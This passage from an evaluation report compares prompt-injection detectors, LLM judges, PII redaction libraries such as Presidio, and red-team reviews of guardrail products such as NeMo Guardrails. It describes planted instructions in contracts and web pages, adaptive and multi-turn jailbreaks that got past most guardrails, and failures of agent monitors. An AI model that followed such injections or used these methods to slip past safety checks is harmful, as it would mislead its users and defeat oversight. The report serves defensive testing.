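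Heimann and colleagues also added two harmless passages to the same contracts, an ordinary clause and an instruction to an AI reviewer. Horizon-Labs scored the edited private contract above the original 83% of the time when the added passage was harmless, and 90% of the time when it was an attack. Much of its apparent success may therefore come from responding to added text in general rather than to attacks.

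The ranking of the detectors again depended on the test. The planted instructions had concerned service levels, and the team repeated the test with instructions about confidentiality, changing nothing else. ProtectAI v2's paired AUC on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. PIGuard moved into first place, ahead of Horizon-Labs.

### LLM Guard's scanner across five tests

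ProtectAI's second classifier was meant to improve on the first, but its false-positive rate on private contracts was about a hundred times as high. Liu found a similar pattern on tool outputs. The first version is hardly a better choice, because it detected almost no injections in the contracts. LLM Guard, now archived, uses the second version.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used LLM Guard's scanner as an outside baseline for detectors they had trained. On an ordinary set of 3,986 prompts, half of them injections, the scanner's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts) was 0.724, close to their best model's 0.730. At a 5% false-positive rate, the scanner caught 33.3% of injections, more than either of the two models they compared it with.

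Akinrele and Gowda also built a harder set in which the 339 harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks. On this set, the scanner's macro-F1 fell to 0.454, and it caught none of the injections at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught only 0.3% at a 5% rate, so a few harmless prompts with unusually high scores cannot explain the result. A simple model based on word frequencies did best on this set, with a macro-F1 of 0.81, although larger models beat it on other sets.

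The classifier also did poorly on indirect injections in the other tests. Mozilla.ai found that it caught 58% of those in emails and 4% of those in tables. Fomin reports that it caught 8% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 4.2%. Its makers' accuracy figure of about 95% may well be correct for the texts they used, but developers should not expect accuracy close to that on documents or tool outputs.

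Harmless texts about security often cause false alarms in other detectors too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 above 0.98 on test data like its training data, but it still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. No threshold gave any detector both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. A help desk for programmers, where many customers ask about security, would have good reason to test for this.

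### LLM judges and the wording of their prompts

In BELLS-O, two specialised detectors beat every LLM judge on prompt injection. In Heimann and colleagues' test on contracts, however, LLM judges easily beat specialised detectors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every attacked contract above its clean version, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for nearly all of them. The prompts probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. Heimann and colleagues asked whether somebody had planted text to manipulate an automated reader, while BELLS-O asked whether the text was harmful.

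Haiku wrongly flagged 80% of the contracts that contained a harmless instruction to an AI reviewer, while Opus flagged none of them. The team therefore had Haiku screen every contract and Opus check only the ones Haiku flagged. This caught 90.0% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

The same team wrote the attacks and the judges' prompt, so the prompt may suit these attacks unusually well. The judges also seem to have screened far fewer clean contracts than the detectors did. Haiku's false-positive rates of 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three contracts out of 60, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. If Opus also screened 60 from each collection, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6% even though it produced no false positives.

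Fomin tested the same 8-billion-parameter judge with four differently worded prompts. Depending on the prompt, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and its false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the most sensitive prompt, the judge flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. The two judges in Liu did worse than the best detectors on the agent benchmarks, but Liu used one prompt for both, so the results may understate what judges of that size can do.

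Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are worse at detecting injections in web pages than in contracts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. In 32,187 pairs the injection came from a real website, which makes this the most realistic set of attacks in these tests. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model, caught about 97% of the injections when it received the pages as HTML, but it also flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of the clean pages but caught roughly 80% of the injections. By the compounding formula, an agent that reads ten pages per task would encounter at least one false alarm in 79% of tasks with GPT-6 Astra as its judge and in 34% with Opus 5.5.

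The format of a page also changed how the models ranked. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML pages but worse on the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector with 0.8 billion parameters on such pairs. It had the highest F1 in every text format and flagged 1.4% of clean HTML pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Training on pairs makes sense because the detector cannot succeed by recognising a page's topic or layout. But the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, as they did when PIGuard looked so good on BIPIA. The detector needs to be tested on pages collected by someone else before anyone relies on its score.

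The selection of attacks also favours the frontier models. A page from a real website entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, voting twice each, identified an injection in at least four of the six votes. The benchmark therefore lacks most injections that such models tend to overlook, and their real detection rates are probably lower than the measured ones.

A separate check can be worth having even when the agent runs on a capable model. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection while working on a task, the same model had flagged that page when it was prompted only to look for injections.

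### What fixed tests leave out

Most of these tests contain far more attacks than an application would normally see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks in an agent's tool-call record. In test sets that mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the samples.

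Abbasi and colleagues then calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of alerts would be correct from AlignmentCheck, a monitor in Meta's LlamaFirewall library, running on an open model. This implies that the monitor is only about five times as likely to flag a hijacked session as a clean one. They tested the monitor without the library's other layer and on a model other than Meta's default, so the full product may do better.

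AlignmentCheck did have one clear advantage in that it reached an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without being trained on that benchmark. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on a different benchmark did no better than chance on AgentDojo, including one that reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo.

Averages also hide the kinds of attack that detectors miss. Liu reports that no method except PIGuard caught more than 39% of attacks in the hardest of BIPIA's five groups. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on *WAInjectBench*, a separate benchmark for web agents, and found that some did moderately to very well on overt attacks but largely failed on subtler ones. How much this matters depends on which attacks people actually use, and there is little data on that. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) investigates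 this for one application, using 196,682 real résumés.

The tool outputs in AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulated and tidier than many real ones. Neither Liu nor Heimann and colleagues tested hosted commercial detectors. Buyers could ask for an acceptance test that replays an agent's own tool calls on clean data and counts how many of its tasks the detector stops.

These comparisons, like BELLS-O, use fixed attacks, so their detection rates are best read as upper limits. This does not affect the false-positive rates, which depend only on ordinary texts.

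## Tests of libraries that redact personal data

A redaction library has to find every item of personal data in a text, whereas a prompt-injection detector classifies the text as a whole. Tests of redaction libraries therefore measure recall and precision over items rather than whole texts. Usually nobody is trying to fool a redaction library, so fixed tests are less of a problem than they are for jailbreaks. Realistic texts are harder to get because researchers can seldom publish real personal data, and many benchmarks use invented people.

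### How Presidio redacts a text

Presidio's analyser runs a set of recognisers over the text and gives each match a type, a position and a confidence score, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*. A second component then replaces each match with a label, deletes it, or encrypts it so that someone with the key can restore it.

Presidio uses patterns and checksums to find items such as card numbers, and a trained model to find names and places. The default model comes from spaCy, a free language-processing library. Nearby words can also affect what gets redacted. In Microsoft's *Leveraging context words*, a simple recogniser for American zip codes gives any five-digit number a score of 0.01, or 0.4 if the word "zip" is nearby. NVIDIA gives 0.2 as the default threshold for the Presidio-based check in NeMo Guardrails. At that threshold, the recogniser would redact the number near "zip"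 but not the number alone.

*Hardening x402* (2026) points out that the scores are weights that each recogniser assigns, not probabilities. A score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of such matches are correct, so developers have to test on their own texts to find a good threshold.

Suppose a customer writes: "I'm Priya Nair (priya@example.com, card 4111 1111 1111 1111), and the head teacher at Larkfield primary is off work with depression." Presidio should catch the e-mail address and the card number, and probably the name. If Priya mistyped one digit of the card number, the card recogniser would reject it because it failed the checksum, leaving fifteen correct digits in the text.

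The head teacher's identity is harder to protect. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists no recogniser for job titles, schools or illnesses. The model for places might detect "Larkfield", but Presidio would leave the rest, and anyone who knows which school Priya's children attend could work out who is ill. Presidio would be working as designed, because Microsoft defines an entity as text that can "directly identify an individual".

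### Why published recall ranges from 13% to 100%

The best result for Presidio comes from *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), which tested it on a sample application that turns résumés into profiles. Presidio found all the personal data and left every business term intact. Regular expressions alone found 88.9% and missed every name that was not known in advance. A faster combination of patterns and a spaCy model also found all the personal data, and its median time of 13 milliseconds was negligible next to a language-model call of about 9 seconds. However, the test covered only one small workflow, and the researchers have yet to repeat it on real records with human labels.

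*PIIBench* (2026) reports a recall of 12.7% and a precision of 15.2% for Presidio. Presidio's F1 score of 0.139 was still the highest of the eight systems tested. PIIBench counts a match only if the boundaries and type are exactly right, so a library that redacts "Dr Smith" when the label covers only "Smith" gets no credit, even though the name is hidden.

Even that rule does not easily explain why Presidio's F1 was only 0.13 on e-mail addresses, which are among the easiest items to find. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every e-mail address in two datasets with no false alarms. A follow-up to PIIBench, *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026), uses corrected scores from a new test file for its comparisons. The original 12.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how much personal data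 Presidio finds.

Accuracy also varies widely with the kind of data. In the test where Presidio found every e-mail address, its precision and recall on locations were only between 0.52 and 0.62. An overall score therefore depends on the mix of locations and e-mail addresses in the test.

Accuracy also depends on configuration. Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio*, written by the library's maintainers, states that results from the unmodified library "aren't very accurate" and that configuring it can raise the F-score by about 30%. Tests of Presidio as installed may understate the accuracy of a carefully configured version, but they are a good guide to what developers will get if they keep the default settings.

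### Informal text and false alarms

People who write to a chatbot often leave out punctuation and capital letters. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared Presidio's performance on 100 tidy sentences and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, mixed languages and similar problems. Recall fell from 89.3% to 78.0%. Presidio still found every social security number and 95.1% of names, but its recall on locations fell from 72.5% to 45.7%. Many of the places were invented, such as "Salaston" and "Kellieborough", so recall on real place names may be better.

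Zafar and Nowaczyk also tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. Its recall fell from 91.7% to 78.7%, and 2.5% of its outputs on messy text were unreadable, which would leave those texts unredacted. By the study's count, it found only 54.3% of card numbers, mostly because it labelled the others as social security numbers. A library that redacts both types would still have hidden those, so this figure understates how well the model redacts.

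False alarms can make redacted text useless. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio had a recall of 75% to 78% on transcripts of maths tutoring, but a precision of only 23% to 25%. About three-quarters of Presidio's redactions were therefore wrong, often because it mistook mathematical notation for personal data. Several large language models matched its recall with far fewer false alarms.

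Developers may turn off recognisers that produce too many false positives. Equalify, a university software project that screens course materials with Presidio, disables the recognisers for names, dates and places because they often flag technical terms, company names and job titles. That is reasonable for lecture notes, but a user who knows only that an application runs Presidio could wrongly assume that it removes names.

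### Other languages and LLM-based redaction

Older benchmarks built from real documents, such as court judgments and clinical notes, are mostly in English. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data and ran five detectors on 1,000 of them. A detection counted as a match if it had the right type and overlapped the labelled text at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 (0.636), followed by GPT-4.1 (0.597) and two smaller models that developers can download, OpenAI's Privacy Filter (0.512) and GLiNER (0.320). Presidio scored 0.195 and came last in every language.

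Presidio did especially badly on the most sensitive data, such as religion, health and criminal record, where its recall was 7%, compared with 77% for Claude. Presidio has no standard recogniser for most of these types, which largely explains its low recall on them. For shortened mentions such as "J. Smith", recall was 2% for Presidio and 84% for Claude. The benchmark also expects detectors to flag text that is already masked, such as "[NAME]", though missing it is harmless.

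Using a hosted language model for redaction means sending the unredacted text to the model's provider. A developer who wants to keep personal data away from outside companies needs a model that runs locally, and small ones do not reliably beat older methods. In *RedactionBench* (2026), which uses its own measure of overlap, the best small language model tuned for this task scored 0.45, while the best model based on BERT, an older and smaller design, scored 0.58.

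Downloadable detectors are also improving. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), written by the model's developers, reports a recall of 72.2% on legal texts and 68.1% on medical texts, compared with 30.8% to 43.1% for earlier GLiNER models. The new model still missed more than a quarter of the items in both kinds of text.

On real medical records, *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* found a recall of 95.0% and a precision of 92.8% for Microsoft's hosted Azure service, close to clinicians' performance. AnonCAT, a model adapted to the task, had a lower recall (85.0%) but a higher precision (97.8%). The Azure result fits Microsoft's statement on the Presidio project page that hosted services often have better coverage or accuracy than Presidio. Microsoft also writes there that Presidio "is not an official Microsoft product".

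A redaction tool built for one kind of document can do well but still miss many names in a large collection. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes a tool for child-protection reports that found 92% of the 7,464 names in the evaluation set. It missed roughly 600 names in highly sensitive government documents.

### One missed item per document

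A recall of about 95% is a practical benchmark for clinical text, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026). That sounds high, but one missed name can reveal whom a whole document is about. If a library finds a share *r* of items, a document contains *n* of them and misses are independent, then

share of documents fully redacted = *r*ⁿ.

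If misses are independent, a library with 95% recall would fully redact about 36% (0.95²⁰) of documents that each contain 20 items of personal data. Fully redacting 99% of such documents would take a recall of about 99.95%, or one miss in 2,000 items.

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured both kinds of failure on 1,000 synthetic documents in UK English and 1,000 in Russian. The documents included contracts, letters and medical summaries, with an average of about 26 relevant items in each English document and 30 in each Russian one. Beskorovainyi left out LLM Guard, partly because it is archived. In the table, "identifiers" are items such as card and health-service numbers, and "names" also covers addresses and organisations.

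| Tool | Language | Identifiers found | Names found | Documents with a whole item visible | Documents with any part visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | English | 92.5% | 58.5% | 61.1% | 100.0% |
| GLiNER Guard | English | 95.4% | 88.9% | 58.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | English | 95.7% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 96.8% |
| pii-roundtrip | English | 100.0% | 99.98% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Presidio | Russian | 91.1% | 60.8% | 87.1% | 100.0% |
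| pii-guard | Russian | 92.4% | 73.4% | 60.8% | 99.9% |
| pii-roundtrip | Russian | 100.0% | 99.93% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

GLiNER Guard's results allow a rough check of the formula. Its recall is 0.954 for identifiers and 0.889 for names, and English documents contain on average about 12.6 identifiers and 13.2 names. The formula, which assumes that misses are independent, therefore predicts that about 88% of documents (1 − 0.954^12.6 × 0.889^13.2) would have at least one identifier or name left visible. The measured share was 83.5%, probably because misses cluster in difficult documents.

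Beskorovainyi wrote pii-roundtrip, so its near-perfect scores should be treated with caution. The test files and rules were public before the final run, which is good practice, but the documents came from the same generator that Beskorovainyi used to develop the tool. The generator also made the task harder for the other tools by adding typos and unusual number formats to about two-fifths of the documents. Presidio left a whole item of personal data visible in 40.9% of English documents without this noise and 89.0% of those with it.

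Once pii-roundtrip finds a name or number, it masks every other mention of it in the document, a method that is easy to copy. GLiNER Guard sometimes masked a full name but missed the same person's name in the signature.

Presidio has no recognisers for Russian identifiers, so Beskorovainyi added some. Russian names also change their endings with grammatical case, which makes it harder for a tool to put the real names back into a language model's answer. In the final test, pii-roundtrip restored about 95% of Russian name placeholders correctly and nearly all English ones.

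There is less evidence from real documents. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports recall on emergency-department notes by item and by note. A tuned version of Llama 2 7B had recall of 80.4% by item and 68.9% by note. The best model, Mistral 7B, had a smaller gap, with 96.3% by item and 93.3% by note, possibly because each note contains few identifiers. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation on Greek clinical text, also reports the share of notes that still contain at least one identifier. Developers should look for this figure or calculate it on their own documents.

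Scanned pages add another source of error, because the software has to read the text and then cover the right area. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested 14 systems on 500 page images of public business documents. By its measure, even the best systems left a direct identifier or a reference number exposed on 96.8% of the pages that had one, and Presidio did so on 99.0%.

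That measure is very strict. A redaction box counts only if it has the right type and closely fits the box that the researchers drew, so a box that hides a name but is much too large counts as a leak. For GPT-5.5 with a tool for inspecting images, 98.9% of the identifiers counted as leaked had an overlapping box that fit poorly. It is unclear how many of them a reader could still see. The study is good evidence that these systems place boxes imprecisely, but it probably overstates how many pages would reveal personal data.

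### Redaction and anonymisation in law

Even perfect recall would not make a text legally anonymous. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, data are personal if they relate to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues explain that this includes identification by any means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling a person out or linking records. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information. California's privacy law similarly covers information that could reasonably be linked to a person or household.

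Redacting a text doesn't necessarily make it anonymous, because others may still be able to identify someone from what remains. Without her name, e-mail address and card number, Priya's message would still contain health information about an identifiable head teacher. A benchmark that labels only names and numbers would count it as fully redacted. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a name, from indirect ones, such as a unique combination of details. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) found that people can sometimes be re-identified even from fully masked texts.

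Replacing names with reversible placeholders is pseudonymisation. Microsoft notes that such data can be restored if the linking key is kept. The data therefore remain personal data, at least for whoever holds the key. A company that uses Presidio this way before calling an outside model still has legal duties for the original text, and should not tell customers that it anonymises their messages.

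### What partial redaction is worth

Presidio's maintainers write in their evaluation guide, "No de-identification system is perfect". The consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) agrees that Presidio "isn't foolproof" but recommends trying it. Its teams have used Presidio with language models in companies that strictly control data sharing.

That recommendation makes sense when the aim is to reduce exposure. Suppose an application sends 10,000 messages a day to an outside model, each with two personal items. A library with 90% recall would cut the items sent from 20,000 to 2,000 a day. A breach at the provider would then expose far fewer people's details. Presidio is particularly good at finding some of the items that thieves can use directly, such as social security numbers. Redaction adds a few milliseconds of delay and causes some false alarms.

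Redaction helps less if it encourages people to share more. At 90% recall, sending ten times as many messages would expose as much data as sending the original number without redaction. Redaction also helps much less when a document will be published or given to an opponent in court, because a single missed name may do all the harm. A person should check every page of such a document, and the library is useful mainly for saving that person time.

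## Red-team reports on guardrail products

A benchmark measures how often a detector errs on texts chosen in advance. In a red-team test, people or programs look for failures and follow up on what they find. They can discover weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but the result depends on how hard they try, what access they have and which rules they follow. If testers find no way past a guardrail, it may be strong, or they may not have tried for long enough.

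### Static and adaptive tests

The benchmarks in the earlier sections are static tests, which use a fixed set of inputs. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts to the guardrail. A determined attacker can still use the fixed attacks and will switch only to something that works better, so a static detection rate is an upper limit on the detection rate for such an attacker. Even that limit can be too high, because Young found large drops on new static prompts.

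*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) explains that the problem arises because the developer fixes the defence before the attacker acts. The attacker then needs only a text that scores below the threshold, so a detector can have a high AUC on a fixed collection and still fail. In a test of the paper's own detector, an adaptive attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to one model and 47 of 50 to another, and the detector flagged none of them.

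Researchers have reported evading several open and commercial detectors in adaptive tests. These tests are small because they are expensive. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used 420 cases for its static test but only 40 for its adaptive one. Defences that let few static attacks through, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. The team chose the 40 cases because they were vulnerable, so 50% is not an estimate for all 420.

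Adaptive tests can also favour a detector. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that its detector held up against several adaptive attacks, while Meta's Prompt Guard let 93% of attempts through in one of those attacks. But the detector's makers chose the attacks and how long to run them, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

### Robust Intelligence and NeMo Guardrails, 2023

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023. On 31 May, the security company Robust Intelligence published *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), a review of version 0.1.0. Its testers used one of NVIDIA's examples, a chatbot meant to answer questions about an American jobs report and politely decline everything else.

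The restrictions generally worked on simple questions. But the testers found it "relatively easy" to get the bot off its topic, and they could then lead it further away, until it answered questions about the Franco-Prussian War and the plot of the *Back to the Future* films. It still answered only factual questions, which limits how serious the failure was. The bot also behaved differently after each restart, and by the end of one chat it refused a relevant question about the jobs report. The testers could not tell whether the guardrail, the language model or both caused the variation.

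In a second post, Robust Intelligence gave the bot descriptions of 50 invented phone plans and turned on NVIDIA's fact check. The bot offered a "plan 55" that did not exist, and the check missed it. In another test, the bot exposed personal data from an invented employee database. NeMo Guardrails had no check for personal data at the time, so the testers wrote one, which they acknowledged might be imperfect. They concluded that developers should remove such data before a chatbot can reach it. That is good advice, but because the test used the testers' own check, it provides little evidence about the checks NVIDIA had supplied.

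The press coverage left out this distinction. The Financial Times article *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) opens with the exposed data and does not mention that the testers had written the check themselves. It reports that the analysts needed only hours to get past the restrictions and that Robust Intelligence had advised its clients to avoid the product.

NVIDIA had stated in a disclaimer that its examples showed developers how to build checks and were not "out-of-the-box safety features". It strongly recommended strengthening them before production use. Robust Intelligence quoted the disclaimer but thought that the examples' immaturity did not fully explain some of the problems. Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research, told the Financial Times that the software was a "starting point" and that the review had identified further steps needed for a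 production application. He added that NVIDIA had received no other reports of the software misbehaving.

Robust Intelligence had shared its findings with NVIDIA. After the newspaper asked for comment, NVIDIA told the testers that it had fixed one of the root causes. It planned to address the other issues in later releases. Neither company's published account identifies the cause that NVIDIA fixed, so outsiders cannot easily check the fix.

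Robust Intelligence sold a competing product, AI Firewall, and both of its posts end with an offer to demonstrate it, so the company had a commercial reason to look for and publicise failures. However, it disclosed the weaknesses of its own tests and called the library "an impressive effort". The review is good evidence that NVIDIA's example was easy to divert from its intended behaviour, but it can't show how well a carefully customised version would have worked.

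### What has changed in the library since

Version 0.6.0, released around December 2023, replaced the original examples with a single sample bot. NVIDIA also added a personal-data check based on Presidio and published its first vulnerability scan. By November 2026, NVIDIA's *Overview* listed several kinds of jailbreak detection, checks on tool calls, and connections to outside guardrail services.

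One of those services comes from Cisco, which bought the reviewer, Robust Intelligence, in October 2024 and built its AI Defense product partly on that company's work. Cisco now sells guardrails that plug into NeMo Guardrails, which it calls "a leading open-source framework".

NVIDIA kept its warning against production use for years. As late as November 2025, NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, the library's introductory page on GitHub, advised against "deploying this beta version in a production setting". By then, Thoughtworks' *NeMo Guardrails* had upgraded its recommendation of the library to "Trial", partly because of "increased usage in production".

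By May 2026, NVIDIA had replaced the warning with a statement that the built-in guardrails "may or may not be suitable" for a particular application, and told developers to check them against their own requirements. It calls only a separately packaged version "production-ready".

### NVIDIA's scan of its sample bot

The published scan gives protection rates for four configurations across 12 attack categories. The table shows selected results from NVIDIA. Each column adds a protection to the one before it, and the averages weight each category equally.

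| Result | No protection | Instructions in the prompt | Dialogue checks added | Input and output checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average protection rate | 65.3% | 81.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Categories at 100% | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Malicious software | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Replay of training text | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| One set of jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

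About three-fifths of the average improvement came from general instructions in the prompt, which a developer can write without installing a guardrail library. The input and output checks raised the average by only 1.5 points, although they brought four more categories to 100%. They need two more model calls per request, so their benefit is worth measuring in an application that already has good instructions and dialogue checks.

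The instructions did not help in every category. In one, they lowered the protection rate from 92.8% to 69.5%, and the dialogue checks then raised it to 99.3%.

This was a static test, so a rate of 100% means none of the prepared prompts worked. The bot ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model, so the results may not hold for an application that uses a current one. In June 2026 NVIDIA was still promising to measure how often the guardrails block legitimate requests "in a subsequent release".

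### The 2025 systematic review

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies 45 jailbreak guardrails by features including when they act, what method they use and how much of a conversation they read. It then tests 13 configurations of nine guardrails against nine kinds of attack, three of them adaptive.

The review uses two measures of security. The first counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then gives a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. The second, the pass rate, counts what the guardrail misses. Wang and colleagues also measured delay, memory use and the false-positive rate.

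The table shows attack success rates for selected guardrails. The averages cover all nine attacks on two models, Llama 3 8B and the less well protected Vicuna 13B. The last column gives the result of one adaptive test on Llama 3, in which the attacker used a multi-turn conversation.

| Guardrail | Average, Llama 3 | Average, Vicuna | Adaptive multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | 91% |
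| GuardReasoner, checking inputs | 13.5% | 15.6% | 92% |
| WildGuard, checking inputs | 14.3% | 18.5% | 96% |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, checking outputs | 22.5% | 50.3% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 85% |

GuardReasoner lowered the average attack success rate by about 10 percentage points on Llama 3 and 49 on Vicuna. Much of the difference arises because Llama 3 refuses more attacks by itself, so a guardrail has fewer left to block. Prompt Guard missed 59.7% of the attacks on Llama 3, yet only 16.3% succeeded. A developer who later switched to a less cautious model could find that the guardrail had been blocking fewer attacks than it seemed.

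In the adaptive multi-turn test, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 configurations. Several success rates were slightly higher than with no guardrail, probably by chance, because the attacker wrote new prompts in each run and the test had only 100 harmful goals. GradientCuff did best, limiting the attack to a 64% success rate, but that rate rose to 93% on Vicuna.

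In another adaptive test, with a limit of 200 queries to the model, no attack on Llama 3 got past either Prompt Guard or WildGuard's input check. Readers therefore learn little from the label "adaptive" unless they also know the attacker's method and budget.

No guardrail was best on every measure. Wang and colleagues combined the five measures into an overall score, but the resulting ranking is a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants security. Prompt Guard came first despite missing more than half of the attacks. Delay and memory make up two-fifths of the score, which favours small classifiers. Llama Guard's output check came second, although it lowered average attack success on Llama 3 by only 1.2 points. For output checks, the researchers count a miss only when the model has given a harmful answer, so the model's own refusals make the guardrail look better.

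On harmless prompts that look harmful, WildGuard's false-positive rate was above 10% when it checked only the prompt and below 5% when it also checked the response. Checking the response adds delay, because WildGuard has to wait for the model to finish.

Several of the review's authors created SelfDefend, one of the guardrails they tested. It came third, behind two Meta products, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The review classifies NeMo Guardrails but does not test it, and most of the guardrails it tests are research software rather than packages developers commonly install.

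### What "trivially bypassed" would have to mean

A claim that a guardrail is trivial to bypass needs to state at least the effort involved, the tester's skill, the access they had and how often they succeeded before it can count as evidence. Reports should give effort and success rate together, because an attacker's chance of getting through at least once grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of an agent's tool outputs that are checked.

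A guardrail that stops 95% of attempts has about a 64% chance of letting at least one through in 20 independent attempts. One report could call it 95% effective and another could call it easily bypassed, and both would be right. Testers learn from each failure, so real attempts are seldom independent, and the chance of a bypass may rise faster.

Red-team results depend on the tester's access. A customer sees only an application's replies, whereas a researcher may be able to run the detector privately and read its scores. Results also depend on what counts as success, because getting a text past a detector is easier than getting a harmful answer from the model behind it, as Prompt Guard's results show.

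A workable definition might be that a person without security training, using only the application's ordinary interface, succeeds on at least half of 20 preset goals within ten attempts each. These numbers are arbitrary, but fixing them would let two testers compare results. Robust Intelligence's review cannot be scored this way because its testers were specialists and it gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. The adaptive tests give success rates, but programs ran them, so they measure computing effort better than human skill.

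The published reports can't be used to calculate a bypass rate for guardrail products as a whole, even with a shared definition of a bypass, because nobody has drawn a random sample of these products. Testers tend to choose well-known products, some commercial terms restrict adversarial testing, and failed bypasses make less interesting reports than successful ones. Each result also applies to one version and configuration. Dividing the number of products with a published bypass by the number tested would mostly measure what testers choose to test and publish.

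### How makers and testers disclose failures

Detection failures become public in several ways. Robust Intelligence reported a failure to NVIDIA privately, then published blog posts and spoke to a newspaper. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports in an appendix that its own detector failed under attack, and states that it does not claim robustness to such attacks. This disclosure is unusually helpful to prospective users who read the appendix.

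Missed attacks do not normally get CVE numbers, and there is a reasonable case for treating them differently from software flaws. Every detector misses some texts, and a missed text may have no specific fix. An advisory for each one would make urgent warnings hard to find.

That case is much weaker when a check fails to run properly. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe two such problems. The library could treat a check as passed when it could not read a content-safety model's verdict, and a separate message-checking service could return a passing result when the requested checks could not run. NVIDIA fixed both and listed them under "Documentation and Behavior Fixes", along with a fix to how the library handles an unbalanced bracket.

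Unlike a missed jailbreak, these are programming mistakes with a definite fix, and an affected application could let text through unchecked without its developer noticing. They deserve a security advisory because a developer who has pinned an older version and watches only for advisories could easily miss an entry in the release notes.

Work on more consistent reporting has begun and includes *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting for AI. A useful public report on a guardrail would include the version, settings, access, number of attempts, success rate and whether the maker has fixed the problem. The tester could privately send the maker the prompts that worked.

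## Who vets guardrail products and what buyers require

Few buyers have the time or skill to red-team a guardrail, so most rely on somebody else's assessment. Registries, directories, auditors and test laboratories all check some aspect of these products, but few measure how many attacks a detector catches or how many harmless texts it flags.

### What each kind of check examines

Package registries respond to malware, as PyPI did after the attacks on LiteLLM and Guardrails AI's library. But PyPI does not test whether detectors work, so one that catches nothing could stay there for years. European law does not require registries to do more. Under the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers hardware and software security, a registry that only hosts a package does not count as its distributor.

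OpenSSF Scorecard is a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It scores how a project develops its code, such as whether a second person reviews changes and whether the project pins its dependencies. Archived repositories get the lowest mark for maintenance, so developers checking LLM Guard or Rebuff, which are both archived, would see a warning sign. Scorecard does not run a guardrail's detector, so its score does not measure detection accuracy. The foundation also offers a badge for projects that meet a list of security criteria, but maintainers assess their own projects. On bestpractices.dev, the page for one AI security tool includes a request for maintainers to supply answers for newly added criteria.

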